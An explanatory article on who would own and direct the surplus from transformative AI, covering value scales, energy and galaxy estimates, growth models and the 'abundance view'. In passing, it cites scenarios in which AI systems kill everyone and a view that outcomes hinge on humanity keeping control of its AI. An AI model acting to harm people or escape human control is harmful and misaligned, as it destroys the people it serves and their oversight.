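# How outcomes after transformative AI are distributed, and how much of the surplus could be deliberately directed

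## What is distributed, and how outcomes are compared

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all economically valuable work, so that human labour no longer limits how much an economy can produce. No such system exists yet, but economists and philosophers study who would own the wealth it could create, what the owners would spend it on, and how the resulting world would compare with the best one people could have had. Economists have mostly worked on ownership and philosophers on value, and they often mean different things by "distributions".

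### Transformative AI, surplus and directed resources

The term "transformative AI" is about ten years old, and its original meaning was broader. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied it to any AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A surveillance technology could meet that definition even if it left most jobs unchanged. Economists now tend to use a stricter definition. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, require machines to perform every economically valuable task better than people do, without help. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, offer as one description a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the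 AI company Anthropic, who wrote of a "country of geniuses in a data center". He meant millions of systems that match or beat the brightest people in almost every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. His description doesn't cover physical work such as bricklaying, and Growiec and colleagues allow that machines may take longer to replace people in physical work than in cognitive work.

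Labour limits output today because tools need people to use them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell gives the example of a worker with two hands, to whom a third hammer is worth less than the first two. Once machines can do both the hammering and the planning, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and an economy can grow by building more of them. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the stock of computing hardware and robots then determines how fast the economy grows.

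*Surplus* means the resources that would be left over if everyone alive had a comfortable life by the standards of today's rich countries. If providing that life took 1% of what a fully automated economy produced, the other 99% would be surplus. Surplus is what an economy could spare, so it can be vast even if its owners keep it and leave many people poor.

*Directed resources* are the part of the surplus that someone spends in order to make the world better. An owner who pays to cure a disease among strangers is directing resources. An owner who buys a larger house is consuming, and two owners who bid against each other for the same stretch of coast are competing. The definition depends only on the spender's purpose, so it includes money given by a donor with a badly mistaken idea of the good and excludes a selfish purchase that happens to do a lot of good.

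*Reachable resources* are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use, including those in other star systems. They set the upper limit on the surplus. Because these resources are so large, philosophers in this debate compare futures that differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

### Three meanings of "distribution"

A distribution can be a spread of probabilities over possible futures. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, compares two invented options of this kind, neither of which specifies who owns what. The cautious option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 5% chance of extinction, and a 90% chance of "common-sense utopia", a world of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with very little suffering and with bargaining in place of war. The bolder option has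 a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 10% chance of dystopia.

Economists more often use "distribution" to mean the division of resources among owners. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000, own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) gives average wealth of almost €1 billion per person in the top group and about €6,500 per person in the bottom half, a ratio of roughly 150,000 to 1.

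Full automation would make this kind of distribution matter more, because people differ less in earning power than in what they own. Everyone has one brain, as Growiec and colleagues observe, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. Economists measure such differences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell puts the American figures at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Wages currently hold the income figure down. The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that people receive as wages, and Agrawal and colleagues summarise a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which it approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. Incomes would then depend on how much capital people own.

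The word can also refer to the spread of value across different uses of the same resources. The owner of a warehouse full of computers could use them to run accounting software or, if digital minds turn out to be possible, minds that live in bliss. Someone who thinks that only conscious experience matters would assign almost no value to the accounting and a great deal to the bliss, though both might use the same amount of electricity. A use's *value-efficiency* is the value it produces per unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that value-efficiency has a fat-tailed distribution, which means that a few uses are far more value-efficient than ordinary ones. Measuring this third kind of spread requires a moral view, whereas counting an owner's shares does not. A person who also values friendship and knowledge might consider the warehouse of bliss almost worthless.

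These distributions can vary independently. A government could divide the surplus equally among everyone alive, and every recipient could still spend their share on something of low value-efficiency. A single ruler could own all of the surplus and spend it very well or very badly, and either could be likely or unlikely.

### The typical future and the average one

Suppose ten futures are equally likely, nine with a value of 1 and one with a value of 1,000. The median, which is the middle value when the futures are ranked, is 1. The mean, which is the sum of the values divided by ten, is about 101. The expected value weights each future by its probability, so it equals the mean here because the ten are equally likely. None of the ten has a value close to 101, so an expected value is a poor guide to what will probably happen.

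Two people with some influence over these futures could agree on every probability and on how good each future would be, and still work on different things. One cares about the typical case, so she tries to improve the nine ordinary futures. If she raises each of them from 1 to 2, she doubles the median but adds only 0.9 to an expected value of about 101. The other maximises expected value, so he tries to make the tenth future more likely. If he raises its chance from 10% to 11%, at the expense of the others, he adds almost 10 to the expected value, while the median stays at 1. Karnofsky leans towards the second approach when he recommends asking, of any cause a funder might support, what its most extreme effects could be, even if they are unlikely.

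The same numbers could describe ten people in one future. If nine of them own 1 unit each and the tenth owns 1,000, the typical person owns 1 and the average holding is about 101. But owning a thousand times as much does not make the tenth person a thousand times better off, and whether it produces a thousand times as much value depends on what that person does with it.

### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

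Saying that one future is a thousand times as good as another requires a scale of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill take theirs from decision theory and define it by two points. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and leaves no morally valuable successor, has a value of 0. A *best feasible future*, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a well-informed observer would judge the odds, has a value of 1.

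To place some other future *F* on the scale, compare two prospects. One is *F* for certain. The other is a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If *p* is 1, the gamble is at least as good as *F*. If *p* is 0, the gamble is simply extinction, and *F* is better so long as it is better than nothing. Somewhere between lies a probability at which the two prospects are equally good, and that probability is the value of *F*:

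A future *F* has value *v*(*F*) = *p* if getting *F* for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction.

A person who is indifferent between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction values common-sense utopia at 0.3. A *mostly-great future* has a value of at least 0.5, so it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. Equal increases in value are equally good, so a move from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55.

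Ranking a gamble above a sure thing doesn't commit someone to taking it. A person can think the gamble is the better prospect to hope for and also think it would be very wrong to run such a risk on behalf of everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point themselves, and without it the scale would look like an argument for recklessness.

A future's score depends heavily on the moral view used to judge it. In one illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a *linear view*, on which using twice the resources well produces twice the value. This makes it only as good as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. The score is so low because common-sense utopia leaves nearly all reachable resources untouched. On a *bounded view*, value approaches a ceiling, and a small, happy civilisation may already be near it. Common-sense utopia scores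 0.8 on one such view, which makes it as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Philosophers in this debate call a moral view *fussy* if it counts few likely futures as mostly great, and *easygoing* if it counts many.

Someone who is unsure which view is right and averages the scores is assuming that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice arbitrary. They also note that, around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe open to human influence was over a billion times larger than they had thought. When weighing options of a known size, a person who averaged the scores would then have had to cut the influence of an unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been. It is hard to believe that a bigger universe should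 make such a view irrelevant.

Even within a single view, the scale must be used carefully when the inputs are uncertain. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the gain from removing all risk of a near-worthless future this century with the gain from making the future as good as feasible if humanity avoids that fate. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would be worth 0.1 of the best feasible one. Certain survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and a perfected future would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. With a 95% chance of survival and a value of 0.05, the ratio is 361, and with 99% and 0.01 it is 9,801. MacAskill remarks that the expected ratio may therefore be larger than one's median estimate. Someone who found the three cases equally likely would have a median ratio of 361 and a mean of about 3,400. But someone maximising expected value should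 average the gains before dividing, which gives a ratio of about 115. That still strongly favours improving the future, but it is less than a third of the median ratio, because the case with the lowest chance of survival supplies most of the expected gain from certain survival.

Some moral views reject the scale. The scale assumes that for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who thinks that a contemplative world and a world of restless discovery are incomparable denies this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that the assumption is very substantive. The scale also assumes that a good enough chance of the best outcome can make up for some chance of the worst. Someone who holds that no amount of happiness could outweigh one case of torture will not accept that in general. Other people think that things can be good for somebody but not good impartially, and if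 they are right, there is nothing for the scale to measure.

A radical non-consequentialist may go further and hold that making outcomes better has no moral importance. MacAskill replies that even this person needs some stand-in for goodness to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy ones. The reply is a good one, but the scale requires more than a ranking, and someone can rank those two futures without believing that any precise gamble is exactly as good as either. Less radical non-consequentialists can use the scale to measure outcomes and still deny that anyone must always bring about the best one.

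### Four views and four disputed questions

On the abundance view, great wealth and personal freedom together make most outcomes good, even if no one aims for the best one. On the ownership view, what most people receive depends on who owns the capital that replaces their labour. On the allocation view, most of the value comes from resources that someone deliberately puts to especially good uses. On the survival view, the outcome depends on whether humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems.

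People who hold these views disagree about how much the value of a future depends on how people use their resources, in addition to how much they have. They also disagree about what share of the surplus its owners would spend on moral ends, and whether *moral trade*, an exchange in which parties with different values each get more of what they think good, would let a minority secure most of the value. Competition or *lock-in*, a decision or arrangement that later generations cannot undo, might prevent anyone from directing the surplus at all.

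## How large the resources could be

The stakes of these disagreements depend on how large the available resources will be. Estimates usually start from energy, because machines need it for everything they do and it can be measured, whereas nobody can list the goods that people will want in a thousand years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began this kind of estimate in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by counting the lives that the light of unused stars could have supported and treating them as the loss from settling space late. Others have since estimated what people could do with the sunlight that falls on Earth, with the Sun's whole output, and with every galaxy that a spacecraft could reach.

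### Earth

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the researcher Carl Shulman asks how much skilled work Earth's sunlight could power if machines became as energy-efficient as people. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, some 20,000 times the 10¹³ watts that humanity uses now. Shulman supposes that people capture 5% or 10% of it, which he thinks is close to the most energy use the planet could sustain. Shared among 8 billion people, that is 1.25 to 2.5 million watts each, which he rounds down to a million.

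A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so with a million watts per person, each person alive could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, so another million watts per person would run 10,000 robots of human size and efficiency for each person.

Shulman then values the brainwork at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed. At that rate, a machine running all 8,760 hours of the year would do work worth $876,000, and 50,000 of them would do work worth $43.8 billion. He rounds the yearly wage up towards $1 million and gets more than $50 billion per person. Reaching $50 billion without the rounding would take a wage of about $114 an hour, still far below the $1,000 an hour that he says some executives and AI researchers earn.

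The $50 billion is what the same amount of work would cost now, not an income in today's sense. Expert work costs $100 an hour because few people can do it. With 400 trillion brain equivalents available, an hour of it would sell for little more than the cost of the hardware and electricity, and 20 watts of electricity costs a fraction of a cent per hour. Extra thinking is also worth much less in some uses than in others. Shulman's example is local weather, where an economy a trillion times larger might extend forecasts by only a week or so.

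Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20-watt figure. Brains show that such efficiency is physically possible, but nobody has built a computer that does a senior engineer's job on so little power. Shulman estimates that an H100, an AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, performs about as much computation as a brain. At 700 watts per chip, a million watts would run about 1,400 of them. If the software were good enough for each chip to do an expert's work, their output would be worth $1.25 billion a year at the same wage, which is one thirty-fifth of the 20-watt estimate but still enormous.

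Heat would eventually limit growth on Earth. Nearly all the energy an economy uses becomes heat, and the planet can radiate only so much of it into space before becoming too hot to live on. According to the summary published with the interview, this is the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around and is likely to push computing into orbit.

### The solar system

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 2 billion times what reaches Earth. Shulman multiplies his earlier figures by up to a billion and gets 50 trillion brain equivalents per person. Providing that many for 8 billion people would take about 2% of the Sun's output.

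Providing for everyone would take a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. If ten billion people each used 10 kilowatts, about eight times today's average by Shulman's round figures, they would need 10¹⁴ watts in total. That is about 3 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output, and the rest would be surplus as far as energy is concerned.

Most of the sunlight Earth could capture would also be surplus, because the same ten billion people would need 1% or less of the amount in Shulman's budget. Expanding into the solar system would barely change the surplus as a fraction of the total, but would multiply its size by roughly a billion. That increase would account for nearly all the possible value if value grows linearly with resources, but it may add little if value is bounded.

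*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives figures for the power available at four scales. The last column shows the share of that power those ten billion people would use.

| Source of power | Watts | Share used by ten billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| All galaxies that light from Earth can still reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³³ |

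To capture the Sun's output, people would need a swarm of collectors around it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sketches how machines could build one out of Mercury. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power goes into throwing material off the planet, and it takes five years to turn a batch of material into working collectors. Each new collector supplies power for removing more material, so the removal speeds up. In this scenario Mercury is gone in 31 years, and most of it is removed in the last four.

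Changing the five years or the tenth would not alter the result much, because the growth is exponential. But the plan would fail if any part of the cycle of mining, refining and launching still needed people. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task a person can. They also mention unsolved problems, such as cooling the planet's core while taking it apart.

### The reachable universe

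Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, which matches Ord's figure. Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses an estimate of about 4 billion, taken from Armstrong and Sandberg.

According to Ord, a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. It could never reach more distant ones because the expansion of space is accelerating. He multiplies the volume of a sphere with that radius by an estimated 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, which gives about 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounds up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain.

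Armstrong and Sandberg instead estimate how far a probe could coast after a launch at 99% of the speed of light. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so it can reach only galaxies that are now within about 13.3 billion light years. Ord's sphere has about 1.9 times the volume of this one. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only "bright" galaxies, and the density they assume for these is about 2.4 times lower than Ord's density of galaxies. Together, these two differences explain nearly all of the gap between their 4.13 billion galaxies and Ord's 20 billion.

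The speed of travel matters more than this disagreement. At a launch speed of 50% of the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's count of reachable galaxies falls from 4.13 billion to 116 million. Ord calculates that a civilisation limited to 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at the speed of light. The energy needed to launch the probes is also uncertain. If the machinery needed to start again in another galaxy weighed 30 grams, even the most energy-intensive of Armstrong and Sandberg's designs would need only six hours of the Sun's output to send probes to every galaxy within its range. With 500 tonnes of machinery, the same design would need 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

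Settlers might not be able to use most of the matter they reached. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and Ord notes that nobody knows how to use either. But if settlers mastered methods such as capturing the light from matter falling into black holes, they would have far more energy than they could get by collecting starlight. Matter falling into a black hole can give up 5.7% of its mass as light, compared with less than 0.1% for stars.

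How much people could do with the energy is even less certain. Bostrom has estimated that the stars within reach could support about 10³⁵ human lives in biological form, or about 10⁵⁸ if human minds can run on computers. The second figure is 10²³ times the first, so the number of possible lives depends far more on whether digital minds are possible than on whether the number of galaxies is 4 billion or 20 billion. Ord describes how waiting could stretch the energy further, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. In 500 billion years, the universe may be cold enough for the same energy to do a trillion times as much computing. Some physicists have questioned whether waiting would help, and Ord doubts that hardware could work reliably at such temperatures.

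Delay would forfeit only a small share of the reachable galaxies. Ord estimates that about three become unreachable every year, or one part in 5 billion of the total, so waiting ten million years would lose about 0.2%. On a linear view, that wait would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one percentage point or improved what people did with each galaxy by 1%. But rivals might hurry anyway and waste resources in a race for space, as a later section discusses.

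All these counts rely on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stops, the limits may not apply. The counts also don't account for other civilisations, which may have claimed some of the galaxies first.

### How fast an economy could grow into them

How soon an economy could use a planet's worth of sunlight depends on how fast it can build the collectors. In the simplest model of a fully automated economy, output *Y* is proportional to capital *K*, so *Y* = *AK*, where *A* is what one unit of capital produces in a year. If owners reinvest a fraction *s* of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate *sA*. With *A* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.4, the economy grows by 20% a year without any new inventions, because machines build more machines and a shortage of workers never limits production.

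Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly show, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, that this kind of growth doesn't require machines to replace people perfectly. Capital and labour need only be *gross substitutes*, meaning so easily exchanged that accumulating capital raises capital's share of income, although some models require them to be closer substitutes. Once the supply of people no longer limits production, Growiec and Prettner expect growth to rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year. They make the large assumption that energy, cooling and electricity grids will keep up.

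In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth can be even faster. As data accumulate, machines take over more tasks, so *A* rises as well as *K*. If *A* equals output raised to a positive power, the growth rate *sA* rises as the economy grows, and output becomes infinite in finite time. Accumulating only data or only capital produces finite growth, but when both accumulate, each speeds up the other. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

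These rates imply very different timetables. If energy use grew as fast as economic output, then at 25% a year it would rise a thousandfold in about 31 years, from today's 10¹³ watts to the 10¹⁶ at the lower end of Shulman's range for Earth. It would match the Sun's power output in about 140 years. The summary of the Shulman interview suggests that a machine economy might copy itself every few months, since some living things replicate in days. If it doubled every six months, a thousandfold expansion would take five years.

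*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. Local planning rules could also delay construction, as they do in San Francisco and New York. Shulman replies that the first country to allow such construction could multiply its income a hundredfold, which would put pressure on other countries to follow. His argument is plausible for factories, which can move abroad, but a government might still refuse for safety reasons or because voters dislike the change.

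A different feedback loop could speed up AI research itself. The usual test is whether doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do. If it does, each round of progress leads to a larger one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this return, where anything above 1 means acceleration once AI does all the research. If the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

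*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and computing power, including the computing power that laboratories need for experiments, as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that making AI smarter is not enough, because unless AI also becomes cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and cannot sustain exponential growth. Even if AI research did explode, the rest of the economy might not grow at the same pace, because people or machines would still have to do physical work such as pouring concrete.

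### Tasks and goods that stay scarce

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, and machines become able to do 90 of those hours at no cost. Each unit still needs 10 human hours, so the same workforce can make at most ten times as many as before, however fast the machines become. If machines take over 99 hours, the limit rises to a hundred times, and it disappears only when they do all 100. This is why economists treat full automation as a condition for explosive growth, and why a few tasks that machines can't do could matter more than all the others. The example assumes that every product needs some of this human work. If buyers could switch to products that didn't, growth would continue in those.

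*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the idea to physical work, which has often been harder for machines than calculation. In its model, some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so output can grow without limit only if people or machines do ever more of those tasks or each extra unit of them becomes ever more valuable. If computing power is finite, people may keep these jobs because automating them would take too much of it. They keep them under unlimited growth in computing power only if there is at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing power could automate.

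Infinite cost is a strong assumption for automating physical tasks. The human body does every physical job that people do on about 100 watts, so a machine that could do the same would break no law of physics. But a task could remain human permanently if customers wanted a person to do it, however much robots improved.

Shulman doubts that many customers would insist on human workers. His example is the nanny, a job that people often say no parent would give to a robot. A mature robot nanny could be available day and night, draw on experience with millions of children, and provide medical care in an emergency. If incomes were roughly equal, then to pay for an hour of a human nanny's time, a parent would have to work about an hour for somebody else, and Shulman thinks most people would refuse. His argument depends on equal incomes. If a few people owned most of the capital, they could hire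 as many human nannies as they liked, so whether such jobs survive depends partly on who owns the machines.

Some goods will stay scarce however much machines can produce. Only one household can have the best view in a city, and only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. If everyone's income rises a thousandfold, the price of that view can rise a thousandfold too, leaving the same household with it. People who mainly want status or a particular place would therefore gain much less from abundance than the energy figures suggest.

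But paying more for a view uses no extra energy. The money passes to the seller, and the sunlight, metal and computing power remain available for other uses. Such goods limit how much better off people become as consumers, but they barely reduce the physical surplus unless rivals use up resources competing for them.

They also make economic statistics harder to interpret. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on whatever machines cannot supply, so measured growth can stay modest even while factories multiply. New kinds of product add to the difficulty because they have no earlier prices for comparison. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates GDP growth from the physical expansion of goods, buildings and infrastructure. Either could happen without much of the other, and physical expansion is easier to measure.

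### Growth in 2026

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts. In the fastest, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. In a middle scenario, by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, full automation takes 20 years. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is far lower, with a midpoint of a 1.25% total gain over ten years, or about 0.12% a year.

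The paper assumes that the world economy keeps to its historical trend of 2.07% a year until the end of 2026. Growth would then have to become more than 14 times as fast to reach 30%. An economy growing at 2.07% a year doubles in about 34 years and is 1.23 times as large after ten, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three years and is almost 14 times as large after ten. In March 2025, Growiec and Prettner, who take the possibility of such growth seriously, saw no sign of a transition on that scale.

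How much this counts against the explosive forecasts depends on when growth is supposed to speed up under them. Shulman argues that computers have so far done too few kinds of work to change total output noticeably. Adding 10 million H100s in a year to a world of 8 billion people would raise the number of brain equivalents by only about 0.1%. In the past, each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, and he expects that fraction to rise towards one as AI replaces people in more tasks. If AI took over most kinds of work and the fraction stayed at a fifth, that would be strong evidence against his account. In the forecaster Eliezer Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, so there would be no warning in the growth figures.

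## The view that abundance and freedom make most outcomes good

Ten billion people could each use several times as much energy as the average person does today and still need less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People who hold the abundance view think that wealth on this scale, together with personal freedom, would make most futures good even if nobody tried to bring about the best one.

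The case for this view starts from the causes of misery. Hunger, untreated disease and dangerous work persist largely because people can't afford food, medicine and safety. In a rich enough world, even modest generosity would pay for these. Beyond that, people want different things and usually know their own tastes better than a planner does, so a free society can let them choose. The life of an ordinary person also seems the natural measure of success. People judge whether Denmark is a good country by how Danes live, not by how many more happy people it could hold.

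Moorhouse and MacAskill call this outlook *easygoing liberalism*, though they describe it only to argue against it. An easygoing liberal wants people to live the lives they want and doesn't much mind which lives those are. On this view, abundance and freedom are roughly enough for a mostly-great future.

The test case is *common-sense utopia*, a world of a hundred billion happy, free people who bargain instead of fighting wars. They can live on Earth or elsewhere and join any of a wide range of groups and cultures. Science keeps advancing without endangering the world. Earth has become a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

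An easygoing liberal would call this world at least mostly great, and that judgement is hard to reject. Anyone who disagrees must prefer a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. But abundance and freedom wouldn't necessarily lead to such a world. It is assumed to have no war and almost no animal suffering, and a rich and free society could still have wars or widespread animal suffering.

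### What its defenders claim

Several of the best-known defenders of this view run AI companies, so they gain if the public finds this future attractive. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, defeating most diseases and perhaps curing most mental illness. He doubts that life would lose its meaning once machines did everything better, because people already enjoy swimming, video games and cycling up mountains even though someone else is always better at them.

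Amodei finds something "overdetermined" about this good world, because many different attempts to imagine one end up in roughly the same place. He thinks this happens because intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy build on one another in a way that destructive impulses often don't. Most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases. Even without a plan for an ideal society, they can easily go from there to thinking that everyone's children deserve the same protection, and then that people should work together to provide it.

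Amodei doesn't think the good world will arrive by itself, however. He expects AI to favour health and the relief of poverty by its nature, but he sees no strong reason why it should favour peace or democracy, and he thinks people will have to fight for both. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it "deeply unclear" whether existing institutions are mature enough to handle the power that AI will bring. His views therefore give more support to the claim that an abundant, free world would be good than to the claim that it is likely.

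In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and says people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that this is a low bar, since people did all those things in 1000 BCE. That is a fair complaint about Altman's claim that life may not be wildly different, but an easygoing liberal can reply that if people already had families and lakes in 1000 BCE, what they mostly lacked was food, medicine and security, which abundance can supply. Altman's optimism also depends on people first ensuring that AI systems act on what humanity wants over the long term, and then making the technology cheap and keeping any person, company or country from controlling too much of it.

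Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, puts more weight on freedom. He argues that the history of democracy and economics has revealed no single objective definition of the best life, so people should decide what matters in their own lives. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* quotes him as adding that no technology can align with everyone's values at once. He plans to give everyone free or affordable access to Meta's AI tools, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

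Zuckerberg's argument works well for choices that mainly affect the person making them. It offers little guidance on how many people there should be, or on how an owner should treat a digital mind, because in those cases one party's choice determines whether another exists or how it lives.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to survive and still leave most people vastly better off, because people also have other income, such as from investments.

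Scott Alexander makes a similar claim in his January 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. The post responds to a fear common in Silicon Valley that anyone who fails to get rich before machines take over all work will belong to a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks it much likelier that AI kills everyone or that everyone becomes rich. He calls capture by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between these two outcomes, and jokes that even then the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

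Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold and shares grow with it, someone with $25,000 in the stock market today will have $2.5 million. People with no savings would depend on redistribution, but a small share of total wealth would be enough. After hundredfold growth, 1% of all wealth would equal all the wealth that exists now, and after millionfold growth 0.0001% would. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

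These figures show how cheaply the rich could keep everyone else at today's average standard of living, but not that the money would reach the people who need it, which is the main concern behind the ownership view. They also assume that property rights survive, an assumption that *On owning galaxies* attributes to a lack of imagination. Alexander concedes that workers in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. He also treats coups, oligarchy and the gradual disempowerment of ordinary people as serious dangers, and urges his readers to fight them. His claim is about how an ordinary person would fare, so one can accept it and still think that some people should aim for a better world than the default.

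### The argument from history

In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg argues that progress in prosperity, science and health has always come from people pursuing their own aspirations. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) develops this idea into a full argument, which it then rejects. Humanity became vastly richer over the past few centuries, even though very few people were trying to enrich the world, or even their own country. Most wanted wealth for themselves and their families. As Adam Smith observed, butchers, brewers and bakers provide dinner out of self-interest rather than benevolence. The argument concludes that self-interest, having made the world rich, might also make the future good.

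The argument needs a mechanism, because people are very unlikely to hit a narrow target by chance if none of them is aiming at it. For wealth, the mechanism is trade. An exchange usually leaves both sides better off, so anyone who wants to get richer has a reason to produce what others want, even if they don't care about making others richer.

The argument extends from wealth to value only if what is good for each person tracks what is good overall. Forethought describes two assumptions that together might secure this. The first is that the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it. The second is that goodness is a property of certain experiences, and that having such an experience makes a person more likely to recognise it as good. Selfish people would then tend to converge on the most valuable experiences. But if only a very alien kind of mind could have those experiences, humans could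 not have them. People would have to create such minds for the minds' own sake, and self-interest gives them no reason to do that.

Defenders can also point out that some things may be both valuable in themselves and useful for almost any purpose. Knowledge is an obvious candidate, since people with very different goals will all pursue it. Forethought accepts that pursuing such things would make the future better, but doubts that it would be enough for a mostly-great one, because people may acquire much less of something when they want it only as a means. For example, someone who wants books only to be well-read will end up with far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

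### Those whom self-interest leaves out

Trade rewards people for serving others who can offer something in return, which people who don't exist yet can't do. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. On the *total view* in population ethics, which values a population by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, the absence of those extra people may be an enormous loss. Yet hardly anyone regards smaller families as a catastrophe, and people who never existed can't complain. An easygoing liberal who measures success by how an ordinary person lives can therefore dismiss this objection if she accepts that extra happy lives add little or no value.

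Farmed animals are harder to dismiss, because they exist. People now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900. Slaves, women and persecuted minorities won many of their rights by protesting, striking and persuading, but farmed animals can't do any of these. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If so, the centuries in which self-interest made people rich, which are the historical argument's best example, may not have made the world better overall.

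Abundance might solve this problem. If a perfect substitute for chicken cost less than real chicken, even selfish shoppers would buy it, and chicken farming would soon end. Digital servants are different because the owner wants the work the mind itself does. If such minds turn out to be conscious, an owner could profit from creating lives that go badly, or far less well than they might. Designers could also make servants that never complain and even enjoy their work, but some philosophers would still consider this wrong. Giving digital minds full rights has risks too, since they could multiply quickly and outvote everyone else.

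Digital minds also complicate judging a future by its typical inhabitant. On Shulman's figures, sunlight captured on Earth could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person alive. If one in a thousand of those were conscious, there would be 50 conscious machines for every human, and the typical life would be a machine's. Even if only humans count, the measure is incomplete, because a typical person could live very well while 40% of people were miserable. Common-sense utopia avoids this problem by making everyone happy, so its defenders are relying on a minimum standard for all as well as on the typical case.

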